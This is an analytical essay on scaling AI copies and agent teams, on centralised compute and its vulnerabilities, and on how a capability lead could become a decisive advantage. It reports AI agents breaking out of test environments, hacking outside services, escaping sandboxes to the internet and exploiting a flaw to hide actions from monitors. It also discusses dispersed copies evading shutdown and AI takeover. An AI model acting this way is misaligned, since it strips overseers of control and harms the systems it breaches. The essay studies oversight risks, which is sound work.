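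Memory bandwidth usually lowers this number. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, although one reading serves all the copies it is running. It also has to read each copy's record of the text so far, which other copies can't use unless they have the same history. An H100 can read about 33.5 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second between tokens. If eight chips split the model's parameters, stored at 1 byte each, each chip reads 12.5 gigabytes of them. That leaves 21 gigabytes for the records of 20 copies, or about 1 gigabyte each. If the copies are working on long documents, with records of 5 gigabytes each, a chip can run only four of them, and the whole cluster runs about a million.

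A million copies is still many times the staff of any laboratory. A firm takes months to recruit a specialist, and colleagues then have to spend time training the newcomer. This is why the software engineer Frederick Brooks wrote that "Adding manpower to a late software project, makes it later." A developer can start a copy in seconds and give it another copy's complete record of the job. Once a cluster is full, though, each extra copy slows down the others, and the developer eventually has to wait for more chips. A human institution that rents the same cluster can run just as many copies.

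### Work that more workers can't speed up

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to decide how many processors are worth buying, also applies to people. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest has to happen in order, the job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

When 5 per cent of the work is serial, ten workers finish 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 16.8 times as fast and a thousand finish 19.6 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 times, however many workers are added.

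Ten times as many accountants can prepare nearly ten times as many tax returns, because one return rarely depends on another. Much of a treaty negotiation has to happen in sequence, since each side has to see the other's offer before answering. The same is true of a medical trial that follows patients for five years. Copies of an AI can easily divide up a million documents to read or a thousand separate ideas to test. Adding copies helps much less with a proof in which every step uses the one before, or with a software fault where each test determines what to try next.

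The formula compares a group with one of its own members, so it leaves out how fast each member works. Suppose a project would take one person 100 months, of which 5 months are serial. A thousand people need 5.1 months. A thousand copies that each work 30 times faster need about five days if the serial part consists of thinking, but still about five months if it consists of waiting for a crop to grow.

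Projects may also have to wait for human approval. If human reviews take up 5 per cent of the original time, the project can go at most 20 times faster, however quickly the copies do the rest.

*AutoScientists* (2026) gives a small example from machine-learning research, in which teams of AI agents (models that act over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser) choose and run experiments. Each experiment was 1.52 times faster with two GPUs than with one, and 2.18 times faster with four. The speedup was smaller than the increase in GPUs because the model took just as long to reason about each experiment. By Amdahl's law, extra GPUs could not shorten around 30 per cent of the original time, so even unlimited GPUs would make an experiment only 3.2 to 3.6 times faster.

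### Passing on skills and information

A firm has to teach a new skill to each employee separately, while a developer only has to copy the retrained parameters to every machine. In the example above, the parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which a 50-gigabyte-per-second link carries in two seconds. If, in each round, every group of chips that has the new parameters sends them to one that doesn't, all 31,250 groups have them after 15 rounds, or half a minute. Someone first has to find out how to train the skill, though, and training on one skill can weaken others.

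People also communicate slowly. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated that speech carries about 39 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They recorded native speakers of 17 languages reading short texts aloud, and multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. A syllable carries less information when the previous one makes it easy to guess, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains. Spanish speakers produce many syllables with little information in each, and Vietnamese speakers do the reverse, so the two languages convey information at nearly the same rate.

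A listener can use much more context than the previous syllable. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to predict each word of ordinary conversations from the preceding words, and found that the speech carried only about 13 bits of information per second. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that all human behaviour amounts to about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion. Other researchers dispute the 10-bit estimate because it seems to leave out the unconscious control of movement. Deliberate communication between colleagues probably carries tens of bits per second.

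Copies exchange text faster than people do, though their advantage in writing is only moderate. The corrected formula for Chinchilla gave a loss of 1.97, or 2.8 bits per token, so a copy that wrote text of ordinary predictability at 100 tokens a second would send about 280 bits per second, around 20 times the rate of conversation. Copies read much faster than they write, because the chips can process all the tokens of a finished message together. A copy on eight chips can read a report of 10,000 tokens in less than a second, while a person needs half an hour.

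The developer can also duplicate a copy along with its whole record. If the record covers 100,000 tokens and takes up 5 gigabytes, it reaches another machine in a tenth of a second. A person would need eight hours to read the same text aloud to a colleague.

Merging copies of an AI is harder than duplicating one. Two copies that have worked separately for a week have different records, and giving each copy both records doubles the memory it needs. In practice, they send each other summaries, which leave things out. Researchers are exploring ways for models to exchange their internal activations directly, which could reduce this problem.

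The number of possible conversations also grows faster than the number of members. A group of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten members and about 500 billion for a million. Large organisations limit these conversations with a hierarchy, in which each member mostly deals with one manager and a few subordinates. A million copies of an AI would have to do something similar.

### How groups of people change as they grow

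The best-known study of team size and originality is by Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which *Nature* published in revised form in 2019. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Their measure of disruption for a paper is

(A − B) / (A + B + C),

where A is the number of later papers that cite it without citing any of its references, B is the number that cite it together with at least one of them, and C is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point. Between teams of one and teams of fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software.

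In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that most of this is an artefact. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of them, which moves papers from A to B and makes C larger. This lowers the score even if the paper is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. It also rose when they scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results. This second measure was better than the original at identifying Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs.

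When Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained, but they used the same score, so the comparison doesn't answer the objection. Huang and Xie studied only scientific papers, so the results for patents and software stand for now. Neither study can show that adding people to a given project changes how original it is, since ambitious projects attract more people and money to begin with. The claim that large institutions are bad at new ideas has much weaker support than it had a few years ago.

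Researchers describe the growth of cities and firms with a power law,

Y = Y₀ × Nᵝ,

where Y is a quantity such as income, N is the number of people and β is the exponent. If β is above 1, a larger group has more of Y per head. According to *How the geometry of cities determines urban scaling laws*, β is about 1.1 to 1.2 for a city's economic output, patents and crime, and about 0.8 to 0.9 for roads and cables. At 1.15, doubling the population multiplies output by 2.2. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, argued that ordinary figures per head are misleading for this reason, because they mix the general effect of size with how well a particular city is doing.

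The evidence for exponents above 1 is weaker than it looks. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* reports that patents grow faster than population across cities with more than 10,000 people, but that the data are consistent with an exponent of 1 when the minimum is 50,000. In Sweden, *Urban scaling and the regional divide* found an exponent of 1.082 for men's total wages. Most of the excess over 1 came from higher pay per head, and the rest from a higher share of people in work. Doubling the size of a labour market raised pay per head by only about 3 per cent. A commenter in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* pointed out that a city depends on farms and roads outside it, and suspected that counting them would remove the city's advantage.

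Firms seem to scale worse than cities, as the falling profit per employee in gwern's data suggested, although profit is a poor measure of ability. Their scaling exponents also vary by country. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) found that companies' liabilities grew in proportion to their size in the United States but slightly faster in China, with an exponent of 1.09.

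*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes using the growth of firms as a guide for groups of AI agents, and asking at each size whether one more agent brings in more than it costs. This is a sensible way to frame the question, but nobody has measured an exponent for the output of a large group of copies. If cities benefit because people who know different things meet each other, identical copies would gain less from meeting.

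### Experiments with teams of AI agents

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, working either alone or in one of four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together without checking them.
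- In a centralised team, one agent divided up the work and checked the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debated with each other until they agreed.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator, and its members could also talk directly.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning. The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

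| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft, a video game about building, is harder to divide because it takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, which everyone could already see, and their messages used up the budget. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team instead of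 a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3 per cent.

Teams helped least where a single agent already did well, and they tended to lower performance where its success rate was above about 45 per cent. This finding held up best under statistical checks. It suggests that teams become less useful for any given task as models improve, but it provides little evidence about tasks that are still too hard for one model.

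The main reason for caution is that Kim and colleagues tested whether to divide a fixed amount of reasoning among several agents, while a developer with a million copies can use far more reasoning on a problem in total. The teams were also small, with at most nine agents, and the models have since improved. The results for fixing software and for command-line work came from only 20 tasks each.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. Those figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work the errors caused. The effect on results was much smaller. Independent teams completed 37.0 per cent of the tasks and single agents 46.6 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. A coordinator did help with some mistakes, such as forgetting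 a fact the team had already established.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law directly by giving teams of one to five identical agents sets of 20 programming tasks. In the most parallel set, 18 tasks were independent, and in the most serial set, 16 depended on each other. With five agents, the law limits the speed-up to 3.6 for the parallel set and 1.2 for the serial one. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the results followed this pattern, although two of the three models fell clearly short of the limit on parallel work. The median speed-up over all the runs was 1.36.

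When the agents had to divide up the work themselves, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, or started a task before the one it depended on was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. As the teams grew, they also sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked without finishing anything. But agents who chose their own tasks spent less time waiting for a slow teammate.

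Teams can be expensive even when someone else plans the work. On the serial tasks, teams with assigned work finished 1.13 times faster on average and used 5.8 times as many tokens. (According to the paper, a little of this went on agents cheering each other on.)

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) ran a larger experiment in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, using between 1 and 32 agents to develop web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. The researchers treat this as the most efficient team size, but tokens per agent is a doubtful measure of efficiency. Total token use rose throughout as agents were added, and the comparison of team sizes didn't measure whether the software improved.

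These experiments are better evidence about present models than about a superintelligence. Working in a team is partly a skill, and developers can train models to do it. In people, this skill seems to be distinct from individual intelligence. AI Impacts cites a 2010 study in which a group's results depended more on how well its members coordinated than on the intelligence of its average or best member. Better coordination could remove most of the overwritten files and wasted messages, but not the serial part of a task.

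### Whether copies share goals

Employees have their own aims, and this costs firms money. In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling called these losses "agency costs". They included what an owner spends on supervision, what employees spend on showing they can be trusted, and what the owner still loses because employees make different decisions than the owner would have.

These losses can add up in a hierarchy. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed a model in which each layer of an organisation carries out only part of what the layer above intended. If that part is 95 per cent and every manager has ten subordinates, a firm of 100,000 people has about five layers and carries out 77 per cent of what its head wanted. A million copies of an AI would need about six layers. They would carry out 74 per cent if each layer also managed 95 per cent, and 94 per cent if each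 layer managed 99 per cent.

There are good reasons to expect copies to lose less. They have the same parameters, so they start with the same dispositions, and they have no salaries or careers to protect. A developer can check that two copies' parameters are identical, but an employer can't make the same check on two employees' minds. If a copy starts to behave strangely, the developer, or an AI that manages the others, can delete its record and restart it. Resetting also erases what the copy had learned about its colleagues. That can matter, at least for people. In another study that AI Impacts cites, groups that had worked together before detected deception better than new groups did.

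Identical dispositions don't guarantee that copies of an AI share a goal. Two people who both want to be prime minister are rivals because they have the same ambition. If training leads a model to care about succeeding at its own task, two copies with different tasks may compete for the same chips. Copies also have different instructions and experiences, and a false report or manipulative message may reach only one of them. If the developer retrains some copies as specialists, their parameters will also differ from those of the other copies.

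The programming experiment also shows that shared goals don't guarantee coordination. Its agents were identical and all had the goal of making the tests pass, yet they overwrote each other's files. Being identical may have made this worse, since agents that reason the same way from the same list are likely to pick the same task. Still, METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated in July without being told to.

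Disagreement between copies of an AI would help an institution keep AI systems in check, because one copy might report what another was doing. An institution that uses copies of a model to supervise other copies relies on such reports, but nobody has good evidence on how often copies would make them.

### Shared mistakes

Groups often beat individuals because their members make different mistakes. AI Impacts describes a 1924 experiment in which people estimated the weight of objects. The average of a group's estimates was better than an individual's, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. This works only to the extent that the errors are independent. If *n* estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

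σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As *n* grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.1, the average of an unlimited number of estimates is only as accurate as the average of ten independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, the average from a million copies is about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates.

Copies of one model probably have highly correlated errors. On BoxNet, a task from the reinforcement-learning study by Cheng and colleagues, the original model failed all 1,024 attempts on about two-thirds of the problems. Kim and colleagues found that agents in a team produced fairly similar text, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical. But two agents can write similar things because both are right, so this similarity doesn't by itself show that their errors are correlated.

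Copies that share blind spots are also worse at checking each other's work. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 1 per cent of its reports. A reviewer who misses a tenth of those errors lets through one bad report in every thousand. If the reviewer is another copy with the same blind spots and misses half the errors, it lets through five, and adding a third and fourth copy may hardly lower that number. An attacker who finds a message that fools one copy can also try it on all the others.

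Using several different models should help, but it gives up some of the advantages of copying, and early results aren't encouraging. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in centralised teams, the average success rate on web research was 12.6 percentage points lower than in teams made up only of the stronger model. In decentralised teams it was 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix. Many of the mixtures included a weaker model, so these results don't cleanly test whether different models catch each other's mistakes.

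Human institutions have the advantage of drawing on more varied views, because their staff had different teachers and careers, and the institutions can also consult models from several developers. But they are slow to act on what they learn. When someone finds a flaw in a model, the developer can correct it once and update every copy within minutes, while a firm correcting a similar mistake may still be retraining its staff a year later.

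## What centralising computation gains and what it exposes

A single developer controls every copy of its model, so it can correct them all within minutes, but one order from a manager or a judge can also stop them all.

"Centralised" can refer to where the chips are, who owns them or who makes the decisions. At a single site the links between chips are short and fast, but one fire, missile or refused permit can stop every chip there. A single owner can give its machines the same goals and train on all of its data together, but it can also go bankrupt or lose a lawsuit. A single decision-maker can be consistent across sites, but it can also repeat a mistake at all of them and may not know what is happening at each one. These forms of centralisation don't have to go together. Google has many sites and one owner, while Covenant-72B was trained at many sites with many owners, but all the participants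 ran the same training program.

### What a data centre needs from outside

Data centres need electricity most urgently. Many have batteries for a few minutes and diesel for a day or two, and then need fuel deliveries or a repaired connection. They also need technicians. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and that faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about half of the interruptions. Robots might eventually do the repairs, but somebody would have to build and maintain them.

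A shortage of replacement chips would take much longer to have a serious effect. If a tenth of a site's working chips failed for good each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. An AI would need new chips much sooner to expand its computing capacity, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taking over a data centre would not give an AI control of any of these companies.

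Governments already use this dependence. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has changed the rules several times since. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and by July it had told NVIDIA it would grant the licences. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. Export controls can slow a rival's growth, but the rival can still use the chips it already has.

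### The Texas pause

Adding computing capacity also requires permission. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that developers had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, on a grid whose record demand is 91 gigawatts. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, responded the same day by suspending its first group study of large users and ceasing to give approval for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

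Data centres could get around a grid pause by burning gas on site. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers that sites using only their own generators might be exempt, as might sites in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. But gas turbines usually need an air permit, and on 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres too. The agency resumed in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, may be stricter. She has promised a moratorium, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

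The pause covered new connections, so it didn't switch off data centres that were already running. A Texas law passed in 2025 goes further. When the grid has to cut customers off to avoid a collapse, transmission companies must reduce the supply to non-critical large users that connected after 2025.

IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* notes that New York began a year-long halt in July. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that more than 500 local restrictions were in force across the country by late August. But the United States has tens of thousands of local governments, and a developer refused by one can ask another, so governments would have to act together to stop a determined developer.

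### OpenAI's pauses

Developers have also stopped their own machines. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used to run training programs in containers, which are closed-off environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that earlier that month OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

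In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs continued. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

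These pauses are good evidence that a laboratory can still halt frontier training once it notices a problem. It's less clear that it would notice a problem caused by a more careful system. In the statement that ANI quotes, OpenAI reported no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it, but a harder way may still exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

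With a single owner, OpenAI could stop or restart without anyone else's agreement. A short pause also sets a laboratory back very little. If its effective compute grows tenfold a year, an 11-day pause leaves it with about 7 per cent less than it would otherwise have had. A six-month pause would leave it with only about a third, and a company with close rivals would find that much harder to choose.

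### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE.

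AWS protects its sites with guards, fences and cameras, which cannot stop a drone. A professor of information technology told AP that the buildings are also hard to hide (*Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain. By September it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the zones in the UAE, according to Reuters (*Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had lost data permanently.

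Most of the Bahrain customers had followed AWS's advice and moved their work to other regions before the second zone failed. An AI could similarly survive the loss of a site by keeping copies of its parameters elsewhere, but it would have fewer chips to run on. The UAE is considering a more expensive defence for a large AI project, with scattered sites and underground, blast-resistant buildings.

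Other attacks have been much smaller. In July activists in Amsterdam threw balloons filled with a corrosive mixture at the foundations of a data centre, hoping to rust the steel. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), the builder said work had continued as normal. In April someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data-centre project. These incidents may make it harder to get new sites approved, but they haven't reduced anyone's compute enough to matter to a frontier laboratory.

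### Sabotage as a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and covert interference in a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. They also recommend that states make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

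Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that studies defence policy, criticised the nuclear analogy that year. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, but a state following MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, based on what its spies think is happening in a laboratory. Jason Ross Arnold's objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) centres on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress.

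Even fairly good intelligence agencies would often mistake a harmless AI project for a bid for dominance. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid. If the agencies recognise a real bid 90 per cent of the time and mistake a harmless project for one 5 per cent of the time, they should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones. If their government attacked on every alarm, about half of the attacks would hit the wrong target, and the victim might well retaliate. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. That may be true, since uncertainty also makes a rival cautious, but a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide and scatter its chips.

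The strikes on AWS are weak evidence for MAIM. They show that a few drones can disable cloud services across a region, but Iran launched them during a war that had already begun and wasn't trying to stop an AI project. Nobody knows whether the threat of such strikes would make a government abandon a project it considered vital.

### How much dispersal helps

Spreading a training run over many sites makes it easier to find power. Epoch AI reports that in the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. It also cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if their operators agreed to cut power use for about 22 hours a year. A developer could fit several smaller sites into that spare capacity.

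Using more sites also requires more permits. Epoch AI's hypothetical run used 23 sites. If each permit had an independent 5 per cent chance of being refused, the developer would have a 31 per cent chance of getting all 23 and a 97 per cent chance of getting at least 20. Dispersal therefore reduces the risk for a run that can work without a few of its sites, as Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to allow, but increases it for a run that needs every site.

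The calculation assumes that the refusals are independent. AWS's zones had separate power supplies but were within 100 kilometres of each other, so one campaign could hit several. Abbott's order covered every waiting project in ERCOT's region. Effective protection requires sites in different countries, which gives the developer more governments to satisfy.

A developer that spreads training across many sites still buys chips from the same few manufacturers, and a court can still order it to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when it has many sites and one coordinator, and "decentralised" when it runs on machines contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. Decentralised training could eventually leave governments with no single owner to order to stop.

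### Finding and stopping a dispersed run

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, think people exaggerate the danger of undetectable training. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if the training is spread across many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies also record how customers use their machines, and could share those records to catch someone who splits a training run between several providers. The fibre between large sites is also hard to hide, because laying it means digging trenches.

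Kryś and colleagues are more worried about that divided run, which they call "compute structuring". It resembles splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a bank's reporting limit. Cloud providers might detect it from how much data passes between groups of machines. But INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes during training, and a developer could vary the interval to disguise the pattern. Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks is moving too slowly to deal with this.

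The larger a training run is, the harder it is for a developer to hide. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 2,900 chips could reach that threshold in 100 days. If the developer divided the run among 20 cloud companies, each would have a customer using 145 chips, an unremarkable number. A run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need 145,000 chips over the same period, or more than 7,000 from each company, which would be very hard to miss.

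Someone could evade the legal threshold well before they could secretly train a frontier model. Covenant-72B, which was trained openly over the internet, used about 800 times less compute than Grok 4. But better algorithms will make smaller runs more capable. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP could match Grok 4 after about three and a half years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or after 20 months if it grows tenfold each year. Reinforcement learning could also make training easier to hide, because the machines exchange less data. Heim and Pilz's reassurance is mostly about pretraining.

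Export controls still matter because dispersed training changes how a developer can connect its chips without reducing the number it needs. Kryś and colleagues expected the largest companies to keep their lead by adopting any useful method themselves. They suggested that export rules should also consider memory bandwidth and the networking equipment inside each machine, which are important for training at scale.

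A training run with no central coordinator would be harder to stop, even after someone had found it. In a peer-to-peer network, machines check each other's work and replace members that leave, so a government could not end the run by ordering a single company to switch it off. As of 2025, nobody had built a fully decentralised training system. Such a system would still depend on thousands of machine owners and their electricity suppliers, many of whom could lose interest or obey a new law.

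Spreading chips across many sites protects a finished model much better than it protects a training run. In the earlier example, eight chips could hold the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model and run 160 copies. A thousand chips in 125 scattered groups could therefore run 20,000 copies, and no group would need a fast connection to another. Once the parameters have spread, governments may be unable to stop copies of the current AI from running, even if they can stop it from training a successor.

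### Knowledge that doesn't reach the centre

A system that is safe from power cuts and courts can still decide badly, because the people who know the relevant facts are somewhere else. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) made this argument against central planning. Hayek thought an economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty. That knowledge changes constantly, and statistics lose it by combining things whose differences matter locally. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide, and that prices supply most of what this person needs to know about everyone else. If a large tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without hearing about the mine.

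Better technology weakens part of this argument, because sending data to the centre is no longer the obstacle it was in 1945. People talk at about 39 bits per second, so all eight billion talking at once would produce about 310 gigabits per second. Each link in Epoch AI's hypothetical network could carry 19,000 times as much. Understanding all that speech would take an enormous amount of compute. At three tokens per person per second, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, or around 50 clusters of the size that could run five million copies. Cameras and other sensors can also record things that nobody would have bothered to report.

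A better reply to Hayek accepts that decisions should be left to those with local knowledge, and places copies of the AI where they can get that knowledge. A copy that sees a half-empty ship could fill it without asking anyone. A firm can give a branch manager the same freedom, but it then has to worry that he might put his own interests first. If copies really do share goals, an AI could leave far more decisions to them than a firm can leave to its staff. The copies would still have to decide which of them gets scarce chips or fuel, and they might need something like prices to do it.

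Neither reply deals with knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering things, because nobody knows what customers want until some firm tries to sell it to them. An AI could run many trials at once and learn from all of them, but it would still have to wait for people to respond.

People also withhold information. In its audit, Texas asked data-centre developers more than 250 questions to get information it had struggled to obtain before. After Abbott threatened to deny connections, 95 per cent of the projects responded. But when ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, only six had agreed by early December, according to KEDT. ERCOT also had trouble working out how much of the demand was real, and in September it left 373 projects, with a combined 302 gigawatts, out of its first study. More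 bandwidth wouldn't have helped, because the developers preferred not to share some of what they knew.

A superintelligence would probably be much better than ERCOT at working out what people were hiding, for example by using satellite images and purchase records. But if institutions feared it, they would have good reason to hide their plans from its sensors and to give it false evidence where they could.

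## How a lead in capability could become a decisive advantage

To gain a decisive advantage, an AI or the people who control it would need a lead over everyone else that lasted or widened. They would have to convert that lead into money, weapons, influence or control of other people's machines, because even an AI that outthinks every institution can't stop an army by thinking alone. Everyone else would also have to fail to combine against them in time.

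All four steps have to happen, so the whole chain is less likely than any one of them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that a single AI project gains the ability to take over the world at 30 per cent or more, even if progress is gradual. If the four steps were equally likely, each would need a high probability, about 74 per cent given the steps before it, for the chain to reach 30 per cent.

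### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, L months later, and capability doubles every d months. The leader's capability is then

2^(L/d)

times the follower's. METR's time horizons double about every four months, so on that measure a four-month lag is a factor of 2 and a 12-month lag is a factor of 8. If the doubling time stays the same, these ratios do too, however many years pass. A fixed lag turns into a larger ratio only if the doubling time gets shorter.

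| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

An accelerating research feedback loop would move the race from left to right across this table. In the growth model with r = 1.5, a first doubling of six months and a follower four months behind, the leader's algorithms are 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's after six months, 3 times after 20 months and 12 times after 26. Rivals who judged the race by its first year and a half would badly underestimate how large the lead would become. With r at 1 or below, the ratio does not grow this way.

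A lead in capability doesn't give a proportional lead in power. A twofold lead in time horizon or in effective pretraining compute wouldn't obviously be enough to win a war. With twice the time horizon, for example, one model can do 16-hour jobs when the other can do 8-hour jobs. Doubling effective pretraining compute removes about 12 per cent of the reducible loss.

Kokotajlo's original argument measured leads in time. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year lead was enough to dominate the world in the industrial era, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough with AI. He thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology.

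*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) withdrew a key step in the earlier argument, which had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A constant lead in time is the best case for the leader, because it assumes that each project relies only on its own discoveries. In practice, most of what a leader knows comes from research that everyone can use.

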